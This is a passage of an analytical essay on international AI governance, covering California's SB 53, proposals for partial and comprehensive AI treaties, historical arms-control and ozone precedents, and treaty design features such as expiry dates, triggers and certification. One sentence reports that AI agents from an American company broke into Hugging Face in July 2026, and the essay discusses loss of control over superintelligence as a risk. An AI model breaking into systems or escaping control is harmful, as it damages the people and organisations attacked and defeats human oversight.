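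In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The company had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wants states to adopt compatible rules that Congress later turns into a national standard. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was skeptical, noting that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

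A national standard could raise requirements in every state or cap them. The draft federal bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 adopted the states' approach to frontier models, but would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Under such a bill, a state could no longer add a stricter duty to the common model the way Illinois did. Meanwhile, on 18 September, Newsom ordered California agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after vetoing the tougher bill (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

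## Should states accept partial agreements on advanced AI?

California and the EU can fine companies that do business there, but they can do little about a laboratory that needs neither market. Only an agreement between governments could limit every leading developer. Researchers, companies and campaigners have proposed several such agreements, but they disagree about whether governments should sign a limited one while a better one is out of reach.

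Much depends on which danger they have in mind. If the main danger is AI-assisted hacking and fraud, a limited agreement prevents some of it, so *a* in the break-even calculation is well above zero. But suppose the main danger is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, and only a worldwide halt would prevent a disaster. Then a limited agreement prevents almost nothing by itself. With *a* at zero, the condition for signing it becomes

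*q1* > *q0*

Anyone who holds this view has to judge each small step by whether it makes the halt more likely.

### Adding to the patchwork

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick applied Patrick's "good enough" argument to AI in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They think AI raises too many separate problems for one body. Explaining the science to ministers, giving poor countries access to the technology and limiting its military uses require different skills and members. They also expect that treaties on many AI issues will be impossible for some years. Meanwhile, governments can agree on voluntary norms, which international organisations can gradually build into their work.

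Huw Roberts and three colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward*. They argued that great-power rivalry and the poor state of existing organisations made a strong new central body unlikely, and that governments should strengthen and coordinate those organisations.

Only part of this has happened. New institutions appeared quickly and mostly without treaties. But the most important voluntary norm, the Seoul ministers' promise to define thresholds for severe risk, did not spread to other bodies and was missing from the next two summit texts. The Carnegie Endowment paper also warned that a patchwork leaves gaps and lets rivals found competing bodies.

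In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body and can send data by another route when one fails. They hope overlapping AI institutions will provide the same protection against failure, and that duplicated efforts will serve as experiments, some of which will succeed.

Overlap gives this protection only if the institutions fail for different reasons. If five institutions each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a dangerous model before its release, at least one will spot it 83% of the time. But if all five need the developer's permission to examine the model, as most international AI bodies do, the developer can block them all by refusing.

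The internet comparison has another problem, which Kerry and colleagues partly acknowledge. Engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet after people had come to depend on it. They could do so because most of the damage in the meantime was recoverable, but the damage from an engineered virus may not be. Kerry and colleagues also accept that any wide agreement on military AI has to start with the United States and China.

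Cihon and colleagues take a position between the two schools. They found in 2020 that a central body would be cheaper to take part in and have more influence, but would be slow to set up. Companies might also capture it more easily, because they would have only one organisation to lobby. A patchwork of separate institutions fails completely only if all its parts fail. Because they feared locking in a bad central body, they recommended watching the patchwork for a while and asking whether the institutions' rules conflict, whether the institutions support one another, and whether they fill gaps in coverage.

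Six years later, the rules seldom conflict, mostly because few of them require anything. The institutions borrow one another's definitions and scientific assessments, but the patchwork has done badly at filling gaps. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues listed highly capable AI among the subjects that international law did not clearly cover, and in late 2026 no international rule in force limits how anyone builds it. That is a reason to want stronger governance, though not necessarily a new central body. Cihon and colleagues also suspected that the real obstacle was geopolitical, in which case a central body would give the same rivals another place to disagree.

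### Starting with what everyone accepts

Dario Amodei's proposal to the Security Council in September 2026 began with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, a commitment no government should mind making. He also asked for verification, incident reports, and common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

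The ban would add little by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members, nearly every state, to develop such weapons by any method. It also requires them to prevent this work on their territory, but it doesn't specify what that means for a company about to publish a model. A new agreement would have depth if it specified this, for example by requiring tests before release. Some governments would then mind very much, because an open-weight model can't be withdrawn if it later turns out to be dangerous.

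US science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltzer, 2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, disagreed and said his country would seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

A ban that every country signs might be useful as a written statement of a shared aim. But it resembles the mild industry-wide programmes that reduced support for strict rules in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. Governments could limit that effect by saying plainly that the ban leaves most of the problem unsolved.

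Amodei also has a commercial interest, since common testing rules would bind Anthropic's competitors. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the Security Council his company would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe. But for a real pause, Anthropic says that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

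### Starting before the details are settled

Sceptics often object that nobody knows what an AI treaty should say, such as which chips governments should track, how they should measure a dangerous ability, and where they should set the limit. Supporters of early talks answer that negotiators rarely know these details at the start. In trade talks, governments begin with a shared aim and a private list of industries they won't expose to foreign competition, and they learn during the talks what the others will accept.

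The history of nuclear weapons partly supports this answer. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the talks failed. Governments later dealt with testing, the spread of weapons and the size of arsenals in separate treaties, working out the details over time. But the first treaty to limit testing, apart from a 1959 ban on tests in Antarctica, came 17 years after the Baruch Plan, when the arms race was well under way.

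Early talks also need a shared aim. Governments called for a pandemic treaty in 2021 without agreeing on what had gone wrong with COVID-19. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others wanted better disease surveillance. The agreement they adopted in 2025 touches on most of these goals but leaves nearly every decision to individual countries. AI talks could end the same way, because the American government wants to keep its lead, many developing countries want access, and some scientists want development to stop.

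### A halt, reached in stages

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt advanced AI development. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for runs above 10²². The ban would start at a hundredth of the level at which California asks a developer for a safety framework. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as many calculations as the ban would allow.

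Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban, but they cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without permission.

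They reject partial membership for a similar reason. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. Six months may already be too generous, because by Raschka's count the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026.

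Even on the Institute's view of the danger, a two-year pause would still be worth something. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though they don't think it would be safe to rely on one. The case against a pause by two countries is therefore that it might not last long enough.

Under the draft's strict enforcement terms, members could sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre in any country that tried to build superintelligence, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory.

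The draft's inspection provisions are weaker than the rest of it would suggest. A surprise inspection would need the consent of every member of an executive council, initially just the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of itself, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can block an investigation into its biological weapons. The draft compensates by giving both countries all the monitoring data and leaving their intelligence agencies to check on each other. Although the draft was meant to be comprehensive and its writers had no government to satisfy, it is still partial where the great powers would insist on it.

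Scher and colleagues agree that no government is ready to sign, so they describe a six-stage path, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

| Stage | What would happen | What existed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and China ban some uses of AI, promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on vital services, and begin tracking chips | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons; later promises were only spoken |
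| 2 | Secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs | A narrow deal on reporting incidents |
| 3 | Talks on binding limits and trials of ways to verify how chips are used | No such talks |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect | Nothing |
| 5 and 6 | Researchers solve the safety problems, and the world then builds superintelligence carefully | n/a |

Amodei would accept the first two stages, and Klein and Patrick would accept most of the first. The camps disagree about the third stage, when members begin to give something up. The scenario doesn't explain why governments that had been exchanging notices would start accepting limits. In the cases where weak agreements grew strong, the reason was usually a shock or a cheap substitute. An incident channel could help by alerting both governments to a shock, but it could also let them say for years that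 they were dealing with the matter.

### Talking without signing

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, would stop well before the third stage. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, written a week before a meeting between Trump and Xi, recommends talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels but no binding limits. It argues that limits restrain those who obey them and help those who cheat or leave. One of its two examples is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated on a huge scale. But the United States had given up its own biological weapons three years before the convention, so it didn't disarm because of the treaty.

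The other example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which five powers negotiated in twelve weeks. They stopped building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and fixed the tonnage of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. According to R Street, Japan left in 1934 and built without limits, while the others were left with navies organised around rules Japan no longer recognised.

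Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, but the treaty required two years' warning and then ended for everyone, so its limits applied to Japan and the United States alike until the end of 1936. In the early 1930s the American fleet as a whole was smaller than the treaties allowed because Congress had not paid for more ships, and in 1934 Congress passed a law to build up to the limit.

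R Street's argument fits the following years better. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that kept limits on the size of ships and guns. It let them exceed the limits if outsiders did, and they began using this exception in 1937. By then Britain had started battleships with 14-inch guns, while Japan was about to start the *Yamato*, which had 18-inch ones. The 1922 treaty had also helped Japan by banning new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. But many Japanese officers hated the treaty system for holding their battle fleet to three-fifths of the American one.

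The naval treaties also show that a partial agreement can grow stricter and then collapse. The 1922 treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the powers competed to build those instead. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. The deal infuriated Japanese nationalists, one of whom shot Osachi Hamaguchi, the prime minister who had forced it through. Officers who opposed the treaties gained influence over the navy. The stricter treaty probably hastened Japan's departure from the treaty system, although the military was gaining power in Japan for other reasons too.

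R Street adds that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. But counts of chips and training calculations are rough equivalents, and tonnage was itself a poor measure, since nobody inspected the ships and both the American and Japanese navies exceeded the limits. However, the same number of training calculations produces three times as much capability each year as the year before, so a limit on them would need constant revision. The naval treaties did not need this because a ship's fighting power per ton didn't grow that fast.

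R Street's model for safe dialogue is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up through a memorandum in June 1963. R Street cites the hotline because it limited no weapons, but the two governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months later. Talks that seem safe because they concern only communication may well lead to limits, as R Street fears and the incrementalists hope.

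McBride and Thierer (2025) make a similar case in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. Thierer works at R Street, so the two essays are not independent. McBride and Thierer argue that safety treaties would never bind illiberal states, that even people within one country disagree about what makes an AI safe or fair, and that inspectors would need access to models, data and code that no company or government would give them. They think the United States should stay ahead instead.

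Their point about values is a good objection to a treaty on "aligned" AI in general, but it doesn't apply to a ban on making pandemic viruses or a cap on training runs. The point about access is harder to answer. McBride and Thierer note that the cost of training advanced systems is changing rapidly, which would make a treaty harder to check. Scher and colleagues see much the same trend but conclude that governments should act sooner, while they can still find the chips.

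Staying ahead by a few months doesn't stop dangerous abilities from spreading, as GLM-5.3 showed, or prevent harm from American systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an American company. McBride and Thierer are right that the United States would lose by binding itself alone. This is a reason to avoid unilateral promises and treaties without verification, but a treaty that takes effect only once enough states have joined would avoid part of the problem.

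### Waiting for the moment

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht supports international agreements but thinks most of the work on them comes too early. The United States needs little from other countries, because it could regulate most frontier models at home if it wanted to. Other governments have little leverage. Nearly all of them have yet to grasp how important AI will be, and they rethink what they want as they learn more. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act. It began as a technical product law and almost failed when AI became a political subject, because ministers had no reason to trust compromises their officials had made under different priorities.

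Leicht therefore expects governments to react to crises with narrow deals, often at hurried summits. The model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and had Chinese and Russian support. On this view, the Washington Naval Treaty was a success because it came when Britain could no longer afford the naval race. The treaty can fairly be called both a success and a failure, because it held back battleship building for fourteen years but could not restrain Japan once its leaders wanted to leave.

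The events of 2026 fit Leicht's prediction fairly well. Within about two months of the Hugging Face attack, the Security Council had met on frontier AI, and the United States and China had discussed reporting incidents to each other. These responses were quick and narrow, and they produced very little in writing, which suggests that a moderate shock isn't enough.

A larger shock might be irreversible. Governments could tighten the ozone treaty after finding the hole because the ozone layer could recover, and they could widen nuclear inspections after discovering Iraq's programme because Iraq had not yet built a bomb. They might not have the same chance to strengthen the rules after an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a superintelligence.

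Leicht is closer to the incrementalists than the essay's title suggests. Because crises leave no time for drafting, Leicht wants experts to write short, separable proposals in advance, which leaders could adopt at a late-night crisis meeting. Scher and colleagues likewise want measures ready for when leaders take the problem seriously. Leicht and those who want early treaties disagree about whether governments should sign anything before the crisis. The IAEA's response to Iraq is evidence for signing early, since it built on a weak system that already existed.

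### The argument from speed

All these positions depend on how much time is left, and earlier agreements took a long time to tighten.

| Subject | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Tighter rules, 1996 | Complete ban, 1997 | 19 months |
| Ozone | Treaty without limits, 1985 | Agreement to end CFC production, 1990 | 5 years |
| Nuclear safeguards | Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | Model agreement on wider inspections, 1997 | 6 years |
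| Warships | Battleship limits, 1922 | Limits on cruisers and submarines, 1930 | 8 years |
| Nuclear tests | Partial ban, 1963 | Text of a complete ban, 1996 | 33 years |
| Biological weapons | Ban, 1972 | Inspections | None after 54 years |

These are the dates when governments agreed on a text, and several of the texts took years longer to enter into force.

Some forecasts for AI leave less time than almost any of these cases needed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Every author thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Amodei told the Security Council that AI could amount to "a country of geniuses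 in a data center" in one or two years if the trend held. An AI agreement signed at the end of 2026 that tightened as fast as the ozone treaties would reach its strict form in early 2032.

This counts against slow steps. The expert group on autonomous weapons has until 2028 to write a text, and the UN's Global Dialogue next meets in May 2027. In June 2026 Amodei was already worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

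Short forecasts weaken the case for holding out for a perfect treaty at least as much. The Kyoto Protocol took eleven years from the start of talks to entry into force, and wide membership adds to the delay. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs in 1947, whereas 125 parties later took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later agreement, however, covered much more than tariffs. Anyone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and refuses every agreement except a worldwide one is in effect relying on states to conclude a large treaty faster than they ever have.

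The forecasts have moved by years within a few months and could be wrong. If they prove five years too early, states could tighten an agreement at the pace of the ozone treaties and still be in time. The extra years would help the incrementalists more than those who hold out, because gradual improvement benefits most from more time.

A limited agreement can also change how much time states have to conclude a full treaty. Suppose, using invented figures, that dangerous systems are two years away at the present pace and a full treaty would take three years.

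| Limited agreement | Time until dangerous systems | Would the full treaty be in time? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | No |
| Incident reports only | 2 years | No |
| Halves the pace of progress after 6 months | 3½ years | Yes, with 6 months to spare |
| Halves the pace of progress after 18 months | 2½ years | No |

In the third row, developers make six months of progress at full speed, then take three years to make the remaining eighteen months' worth. The limited agreement would come too late if governments took a year longer to conclude it. It would also fail if the officials who would negotiate the full treaty spent the first six months on the limited agreement instead, because the treaty would then take three and a half years and arrive at the same time as the dangerous systems.

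The need for speed therefore favours agreements that involve very few governments and slow development. The Washington conference took only twelve weeks because five powers negotiated and one of them, the United States, opened by offering to scrap its own ships. As of late 2026, no arrangement between governments slows any AI developer down. If advanced AI arrives as soon as the short forecasts predict, the incident channel and the summits are worth officials' time only if they make it easier to agree on an arrangement that does.

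## Which design features help a weak agreement grow stronger?

Governments that can agree only on mild limits can still negotiate how those limits may change later. A reluctant member can keep a rule mild only if changing it requires that member's consent, and officials can neglect a problem more easily if they have no deadline for returning to it.

### Reviews and expiry dates

A scheduled review makes members meet on a set date to consider whether an agreement is working. This counters complacency by bringing the agreement back to the attention of ministers and the press. But members can hold the review without changing anything, so a member with a veto can still block changes.

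An expiry date is stronger because the agreement lapses unless members renew it, so a member that blocks a better rule risks losing the weak one too.

Fixed terms are common in international agreements. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) found them in more than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones in a random sample registered with the United Nations. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that fixed terms insure governments against costs they can't foresee, which makes them more willing to sign. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* adds that existing institutions also affect how long governments commit themselves. None of this shows that agreements with expiry dates become stricter, since a government may want an end date so that it can leave.

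The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some evidence that a scheduled decision on extension can help strengthen an agreement. After 25 years, its members had to decide whether to extend it permanently or for a fixed period. In 1995 the nuclear powers wanted a permanent extension. Other members agreed, but obtained a stronger review process and a commitment to finish negotiating the complete test ban by 1996. Those talks were already under way, so the extension decision probably deserves only part of the credit. The other members also gave up their leverage by making the treaty permanent. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document.

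If an agreement has an expiry date, its members may lose the protection it already gives them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

### Majority votes and stricter national rules

If a majority can amend an agreement, no single member can block changes. The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure works this way. But governments that fear being outvoted may refuse to join. One compromise is tacit acceptance, in which an adopted amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough members object.

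Shipping shows how much amendment rules can matter. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, two-thirds of the members had to actively accept an amendment, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance for most technical rules, which means amendments take effect unless enough members object, and governments have since updated it many times. But tacit acceptance only helps once members have adopted a change, so it didn't help in 2025, when they postponed adopting a shipping emissions plan.

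A clause allowing members to adopt stricter rules keeps a weak agreement from becoming a ceiling, because governments that want to go further don't need to negotiate a second treaty or get reluctant members' permission. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that in aviation, many countries treat the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a baseline and add their own requirements for foreign aircraft. After a Russian airliner from Sharm el Sheikh in Egypt crashed in 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the resort and did not have to wait for the international standard to change.

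A clause that lets countries set stricter standards than the agreement requires doesn't make other countries adopt them. It also leaves companies with different rules in different countries, and an exporter may challenge the stricter ones as trade barriers.

### Ratchets and triggers

The Paris Agreement says that each new climate pledge will go further than a country's last one. A rule like this makes the first pledge a minimum for later ones, but it also gives governments a reason to start low. A country that expects to cut emissions by 40% could pledge 20%, then 30%, then 40%, and satisfy the rule each time without doing more than it had planned.

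Similarly, WTO members promise not to raise tariffs above certain ceilings, but many set these ceilings far above the tariffs they charge. India's average ceiling is about 50%, roughly three times its average tariff. A ratchet also needs a common measure of progress and someone to check it. Sabel and Victor (2016), in *Making the Paris Process More Effective*, called the first Paris pledges "a grab bag of promises and visions" and complained that governments had no mechanism for reviewing whether they were keeping their pledges.

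A trigger clause imposes stricter requirements when something measurable happens, without a new negotiation. It can reduce resistance from firms that have adapted to the mild rule, because they know the stricter rule in advance. If factory owners know that the emissions limit will fall from 100 units to 50 when pollution reaches a stated level, they have reason to buy the better filter at the start.

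The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme had an unusually strong trigger. If one of the participating powers reported serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, probably in part because their right to do so was about to expire. Russia and China disputed its validity, and without their cooperation the restored sanctions were weaker than the agreement provided for.

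Governments have to agree on a trigger before the danger arrives, when they feel less pressure to act. The Seoul ministers promised to define thresholds for AI but have not done so, which suggests how hard agreeing in advance can be.

### Verification before strict limits

If inspectors start work under a mild rule, negotiators can later show that those inspectors can check a stricter one. This answers the common objection that compliance with strong treaties can't be checked. The nuclear inspectors' experience before 1991, for example, made wider inspections easier to organise. Just over half of the agreements in Koremenos's sample provide for monitoring, though sometimes only by the members themselves. An international organisation takes part in monitoring 63% of the disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

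For AI, some of this work could start without a treaty. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend that governments make cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computing power they use. They consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to verify an agreement, followed by remote sensing, inspections and monitoring devices in the chips themselves. These devices need more research, and owners might have to modify or replace chips already in use.

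Early verification costs money and can expose commercial or military secrets. It can also create false confidence if inspectors see only what a government declares, as they did in Iraq.

### Learning what is possible, with a penalty for refusing

Charles Sabel, a legal scholar at Columbia University, and David Victor combine several of these features in an approach called experimentalist governance. Sabel and Victor think one comprehensive bargain works well when governments know what they want and what it will cost. When they don't, cautious negotiators may prefer deadlock to a promise they might be unable to keep. Governments should then proceed in steps:

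1. Agree that a problem is urgent and set a provisional goal.
2. Let regulators, companies and local groups try their own solutions, provided they report the results.
3. Have others doing similar work review those results.
4. Tighten, relax or extend the goal, then repeat the process.

Those who refuse to take part face a "penalty default", an outcome they would find much worse than cooperation, such as losing access to a valuable market.

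The ozone treaty is their main example. *Fixing the Climate*, an interview about Sabel and Victor's book of the same name, reports that experts at first thought substitutes could be found for only about half of the products that endangered the ozone layer (Barbera and Sabel 2023). *Global Experimentalist Governance* describes how committees of industrial users, regulators and other specialists visited factories, tested alternatives and allowed exemptions where there was no alternative (De Burca, Keohane and Sabel 2014). Members reassessed the controls every four years in light of the experts' findings.

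The penalty matters because firms often know more than regulators about what is feasible. Sabel's example is California's regulation of car emissions. The regulator threatened to impose demanding standards but offered to revise them as evidence came in. The regulator would have learned little if every carmaker had stayed silent, but each feared that a rival would talk first and shape the rule around its own technology, so they began sharing what they knew.

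Without a credible penalty, firms and governments can stall. De Burca and colleagues concede that the approach is probably unworkable when nobody can threaten reluctant parties whose cooperation is essential. They also doubt it will work well when members disagree sharply over who should bear the costs and when mistakes could be severe and irreversible.

Sabel conceded to Barbera that palm oil producers shut out of Europe and North America can sell in poorer markets instead, but argued that ambitious countries won't settle for those markets. China had recently invested in factories that made ozone-destroying chemicals, yet it joined the ozone treaty because it could not otherwise export refrigerators to rich countries.

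The threat may work less well against a larger industry. Battistoni points out in *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation* that chlorofluorocarbon production was worth about $2.2 billion in 1987, while oil and gas companies had revenues of about $2.5 trillion in 2019. The main chemical producers could also earn more from the substitutes, whereas oil companies have no such easy substitute. Sabel and Victor reply that interests can change during the process. Most carmakers opposed decarbonisation until about 2010, but many later competed to sell electric cars. This is a fair answer for companies that can change their products, but it is less useful for working out how to start when the most powerful participants expect to lose.

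Advanced AI fits the approach in one respect, because nobody knows which safety measures will work. But a failed trial could cause irreversible harm, and the United States, which could impose the strongest penalty on other countries, would also be the hardest for them to threaten.

### A treaty that tightens as AI advances

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would regulate models trained with more than a certain number of calculations. Other proposals for international agreements set this threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. Under Scholefield and colleagues' treaty, national AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold, and could add other measures of risk.

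A fixed computing threshold would soon be out of date. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the threshold would have to drop tenfold in a little over two years, and ratifying a treaty amendment could take longer.

A project that crossed the threshold could continue, but public auditors with access to the model's internal workings would test the model at intervals during development. Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and management. The institutes could also require the developer to present evidence that the risks stay below set levels. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that development paused.

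Ideally, the treaty would cover both civilian and military models, and it would need both the United States and China to join in order to be effective. A government that doubts the danger might accept this treaty more readily than an immediate halt, since it could expect its own models to pass. The treaty would then become stricter as models became more dangerous, without needing amendments.

The main difficulty is deciding when a model has failed. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause when the institutes determine that it does. The institutes might often be unable to establish either. Britain's institute has acknowledged that tests cannot yet certify that a model is safe. The treaty could stop most frontier development if uncertainty were enough to trigger a pause, but it might never stop any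 if the institutes first had to establish that the risk was unacceptable.

The institutes also belong to governments. The proposal doesn't explain what would happen if the American institute approved an American model and its Chinese counterpart objected. Each government would be responsible for pausing its own developers, so a disagreement could leave the strictest duty without effect.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

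Trager and colleagues concentrate on giving countries a reason to join. They propose an International AI Organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would need adequate rules and the ability to enforce them. In one version of the plan, it would license developers, large data centres and any model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations.

Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified countries. A country that joined would keep its customers and its access to chips, and the organisation could monitor companies for governments that lacked the staff. In the stronger version, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing outsiders would then be automatic unless governments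 made an effort to avoid it.

Joining becomes more attractive as membership grows. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of AI products a year, and meeting the standard would cost it $2 billion a year.

| Share of its exports that go to certified countries | Yearly loss if it stays out | Net benefit of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 20% | $2 billion | $0 |
| 50% | $5 billion | $3 billion |

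The same arithmetic can also lead countries to leave. If certified countries buy 50% of the country's exports and a member that buys 35% leaves, the remaining members buy only 15%. The country would then save $0.5 billion a year by leaving too. Trager and colleagues warn that a key state's departure could set off a cascade of such exits.

Trager and colleagues point to existing systems that tie market access to international standards. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet those standards. But officials can see where a plane comes from more easily than they can tell which model helped to design a product, and anyone can download an open-weight model without passing through customs. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than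 physical goods.

Certification also needs a minimum standard that governments accept. If they set it low to attract members, the certificate could reassure the public about weak rules, and firms would adapt to those rules. Trade penalties could make countries obey the standard, but members would still need a way to raise it.

### Easy to tighten, easy to loosen

Features that let members tighten an agreement can also let them weaken it. Two-thirds of the members could vote to raise the limit as well as lower it. The safety institutes could raise the AI threshold under pressure from governments that wanted fewer audits. An expiry date lets keen members demand more, but also lets reluctant ones leave without breaking a promise.

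Flexibility can still be worth this risk because it attracts members. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer compares flexible terms to an insurance policy because they let a government revise or renounce its commitments if the expected benefits don't appear. The typical agreement in Koremenos's sample has a withdrawal clause, so a treaty that governments could never leave would be unusual and would probably have few members.

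Negotiators can make loosening harder than tightening, for example by requiring a simple majority for a stricter rule and three-quarters for a weaker one. They can also require long notice before a member leaves, though developers might release several generations of AI models during a year's notice. These protections can backfire when nobody knows the right standard. If members set a threshold too low, making the rule too strict, a minority could block them from raising it. A government that foresaw this would have more reason to vote against the stricter rule or stay out of the agreement.
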